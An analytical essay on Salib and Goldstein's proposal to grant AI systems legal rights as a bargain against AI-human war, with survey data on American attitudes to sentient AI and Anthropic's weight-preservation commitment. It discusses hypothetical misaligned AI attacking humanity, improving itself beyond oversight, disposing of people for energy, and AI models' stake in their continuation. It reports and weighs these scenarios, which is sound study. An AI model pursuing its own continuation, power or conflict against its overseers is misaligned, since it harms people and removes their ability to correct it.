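Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, suspicion alone can start a war, as in the game of restraint and attack. Peace can survive more suspicion when trade is worth more. If long-run trade is worth 5,100 to each side, peace is a side's better choice only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 9%. At 6,000 the limit is 50%, and at 10,000 it is 83%. Talk of enmity would therefore be most dangerous when the two sides had little to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AI systems rights early, before they become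 dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to cooperate.

### Objections to the proposal

An AI could use its earnings to become strong enough to defeat humanity. Salib and Goldstein raise several objections to their own proposal, and accept that AI rights could replace an early war that humans might win with a later one they would certainly lose. They would therefore forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and heavily penalize any that did. They also suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which would hurt an AI more than people.

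Their main reply is that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting it rights can at worst delay the conflict. This reply depends on knowing how powerful an AI is. If developers could keep it under control, giving it money and legal protection might create a danger. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it will be hard to know when systems are about to become that powerful. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) makes a similar case for limited rights, but only if companies keep deploying systems that can threaten or bargain and nobody has a credible way to control them.

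Peace through trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could remain valuable even if AI did every job better. Suppose that in one hour an AI can either design ten drugs or repair ten servers, while a person can repair one server and can't design drugs. If ten people repair the servers, the AI has an extra hour to design drugs, so it can gain by hiring them. But it would have no reason to hire them if it could cheaply run another copy of itself, and it might have a reason to get rid of them if it needed the energy that keeps them alive.

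A game with two players also leaves out conflicts within each side. Salib and Goldstein defend this simplification by pointing out that models of war often treat a country as one player, and that copies of an AI with identical goals might act as one. But AI systems from rival companies might have different goals, and one could attack while the others traded peacefully.

On the human side, some people would gain from the bargain and others would lose. A drug company that bought a vaccine design from an AI would gain, while a chemist who lost her job to that AI might not. Salib and Goldstein mention the American workers who were left behind when jobs moved to China in the early 2000s. In their game, humanity keeps the bargain if its total gains are large enough, but in an election, the people who lost from it could vote to end it.

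### How voters could break the bargain, or give away too much

Salib and Goldstein recognise that a future government could change the law, for example by taxing AI systems so heavily that their property rights meant little. They think this is unlikely because it would destroy the benefits of trade. Goldstein's paper on war suggests why a government might do it anyway. Leaders could blame AI for lost jobs, and people may see AI systems as a low-status out-group. A campaign against AI could also distract the public from problems at home, which some scholars believe is why Argentina's rulers started the 1982 Falklands war.

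These arguments make it plausible that hostility could lead to broken promises. They don't show that current opinion polls can help predict whether a promise to an AI would last, or that an AI would read the polls that way. Polls about today's chatbots may reveal little about how voters would treat a system that had traded with them for ten years. Still, the machine penalty suggests that some people would feel little guilt about cheating an AI. An AI that wanted to be paid in computing time would also need data centres, which most Americans don't want nearby.

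Salib and Goldstein respond to the objection that AI rights might be hard to withdraw by arguing that people would probably unite to override those rights after a serious attack by AI. This may reassure humans, but it makes the promise look weaker to a well-behaved AI, which has reason to worry that it could lose its rights because of something another system did. Putting the rights in a constitution would make the promise more credible, but it would also make a mistake harder to correct.

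Voters might mistakenly grant rights to a misaligned AI system because they had grown fond of it. In *AI rights will divide us*, Lucius Caviola, who studies how society may respond to digital minds, expects many people to form strong emotional bonds with AI companions, some of which may ask for more freedom. If AI systems gained the rights to vote and reproduce, they could soon outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

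### What Americans think about sentient AI

The best survey evidence on these attitudes comes from the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. A sentient AI would be able to have feelings, such as pleasure or pain. The first wave covered 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021, and two surveys in 2023 brought the total to 3,500.

| Share who agreed | 2021 | 2023 |
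|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI systems deserve respectful treatment | 75% | 71% |
| Sentient AI systems should have legal rights | 37% | 38% |
| Governments should ban the development of sentient AI | 58% | 62% |

The percentages leave out people who answered "No opinion", so they overstate the share of all adults who agreed. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that overall moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023, but support for respectful treatment did not, and support for legal rights barely changed. The paper also gives a higher figure of 69% for a ban on sentient AI in 2023, probably because the two surveys that year asked about it differently. In the same year, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

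People can consistently want AI systems to be treated with respect and also want them banned. Someone can oppose human cloning and still believe that a cloned child should have the same rights as any other. But this combination would put an AI in an awkward position, since many of the people who wanted it treated well would also think nobody should have built it.

Public opinion on AI rights is hard to guess. Forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted that about 15% of Americans would support legal rights for sentient AI and 24% a ban. The Sentience Institute found more than twice as much support for each. An AI trying to predict how voters would treat it might make similar mistakes.

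In November and December 2024, a third wave found that support for a ban on developing sentient AI had risen to 66%. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared this sample of 1,099 adults, matched to the census on six characteristics, with 1,510 people recruited through Prolific. Only 57% of the Prolific sample supported the ban. Its members were more familiar with AI and expressed less concern about its risks and less moral concern for it. Experiments that rely on Prolific may therefore underestimate both the fear and the sympathy that a government would face. The main sample is better, but it was not drawn at random.

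*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave in 2025, so the 2024 figures are not its latest data.

The AIMS questions about respect and legal rights concern sentient AI, while Salib and Goldstein's proposal would apply to systems that feel nothing. An earlier survey that Caviola cites may be more relevant. It found that people were more willing to give robots basic rights, such as access to energy, than civil rights, such as voting and owning property. Owning property is one of the rights the proposal requires.

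A better survey would describe the bargain. It could tell a random half of respondents that contract rights were meant to protect humans and the other half that they were meant to benefit AI. It could then ask everyone whether they would keep the rights after an AI system had caused a fatal accident. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would show whether support for the rights depended on the reason given for them and how easily that support might collapse.

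### Why disagreement could last

Instability could be a problem even if most people were neither hostile nor sentimental. In *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* (2026), a revised version of the earlier argument, Caviola predicts deep disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious and what rights they should have. Nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine, and AI systems can seem human even though they work very differently inside. People also have conflicting interests, since a company that earns money from AI labour has a reason to deny that AI systems deserve rights and someone in love with a chatbot has a reason to insist that they do.

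Respondents to the 2024 AIMS survey were already somewhat divided on whether sentient AI exists today: 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. If political parties took opposite sides, one government might grant AI systems rights that the next would cancel. Caviola lists political polarization and unstable regulation among the risks. Frequent reversals could be worse for a bargain with AI than modest but steady protection, because neither humans nor AI systems could count on future trade.

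Google DeepMind's *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) recommends continuing public deliberation, in the hope that people who disagree about AI consciousness can still find policies they all accept. Salib and Goldstein's approach could help, since people can trade with an AI without agreeing that it is conscious.

### What companies have promised their models

The DeepMind paper is research, not a commitment to the company's own models. Anthropic made a modest commitment of that kind in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

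Storing weights costs little, so Anthropic has less reason to break this promise than a more generous one. But a stored model can't pursue any goals. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar case in which a company obeys a ban on deleting an old system but gives nearly all its computers to the successor. A model also can't sue Anthropic for breaking the promise, so for now it has to rely on the company's goodwill and reputation.
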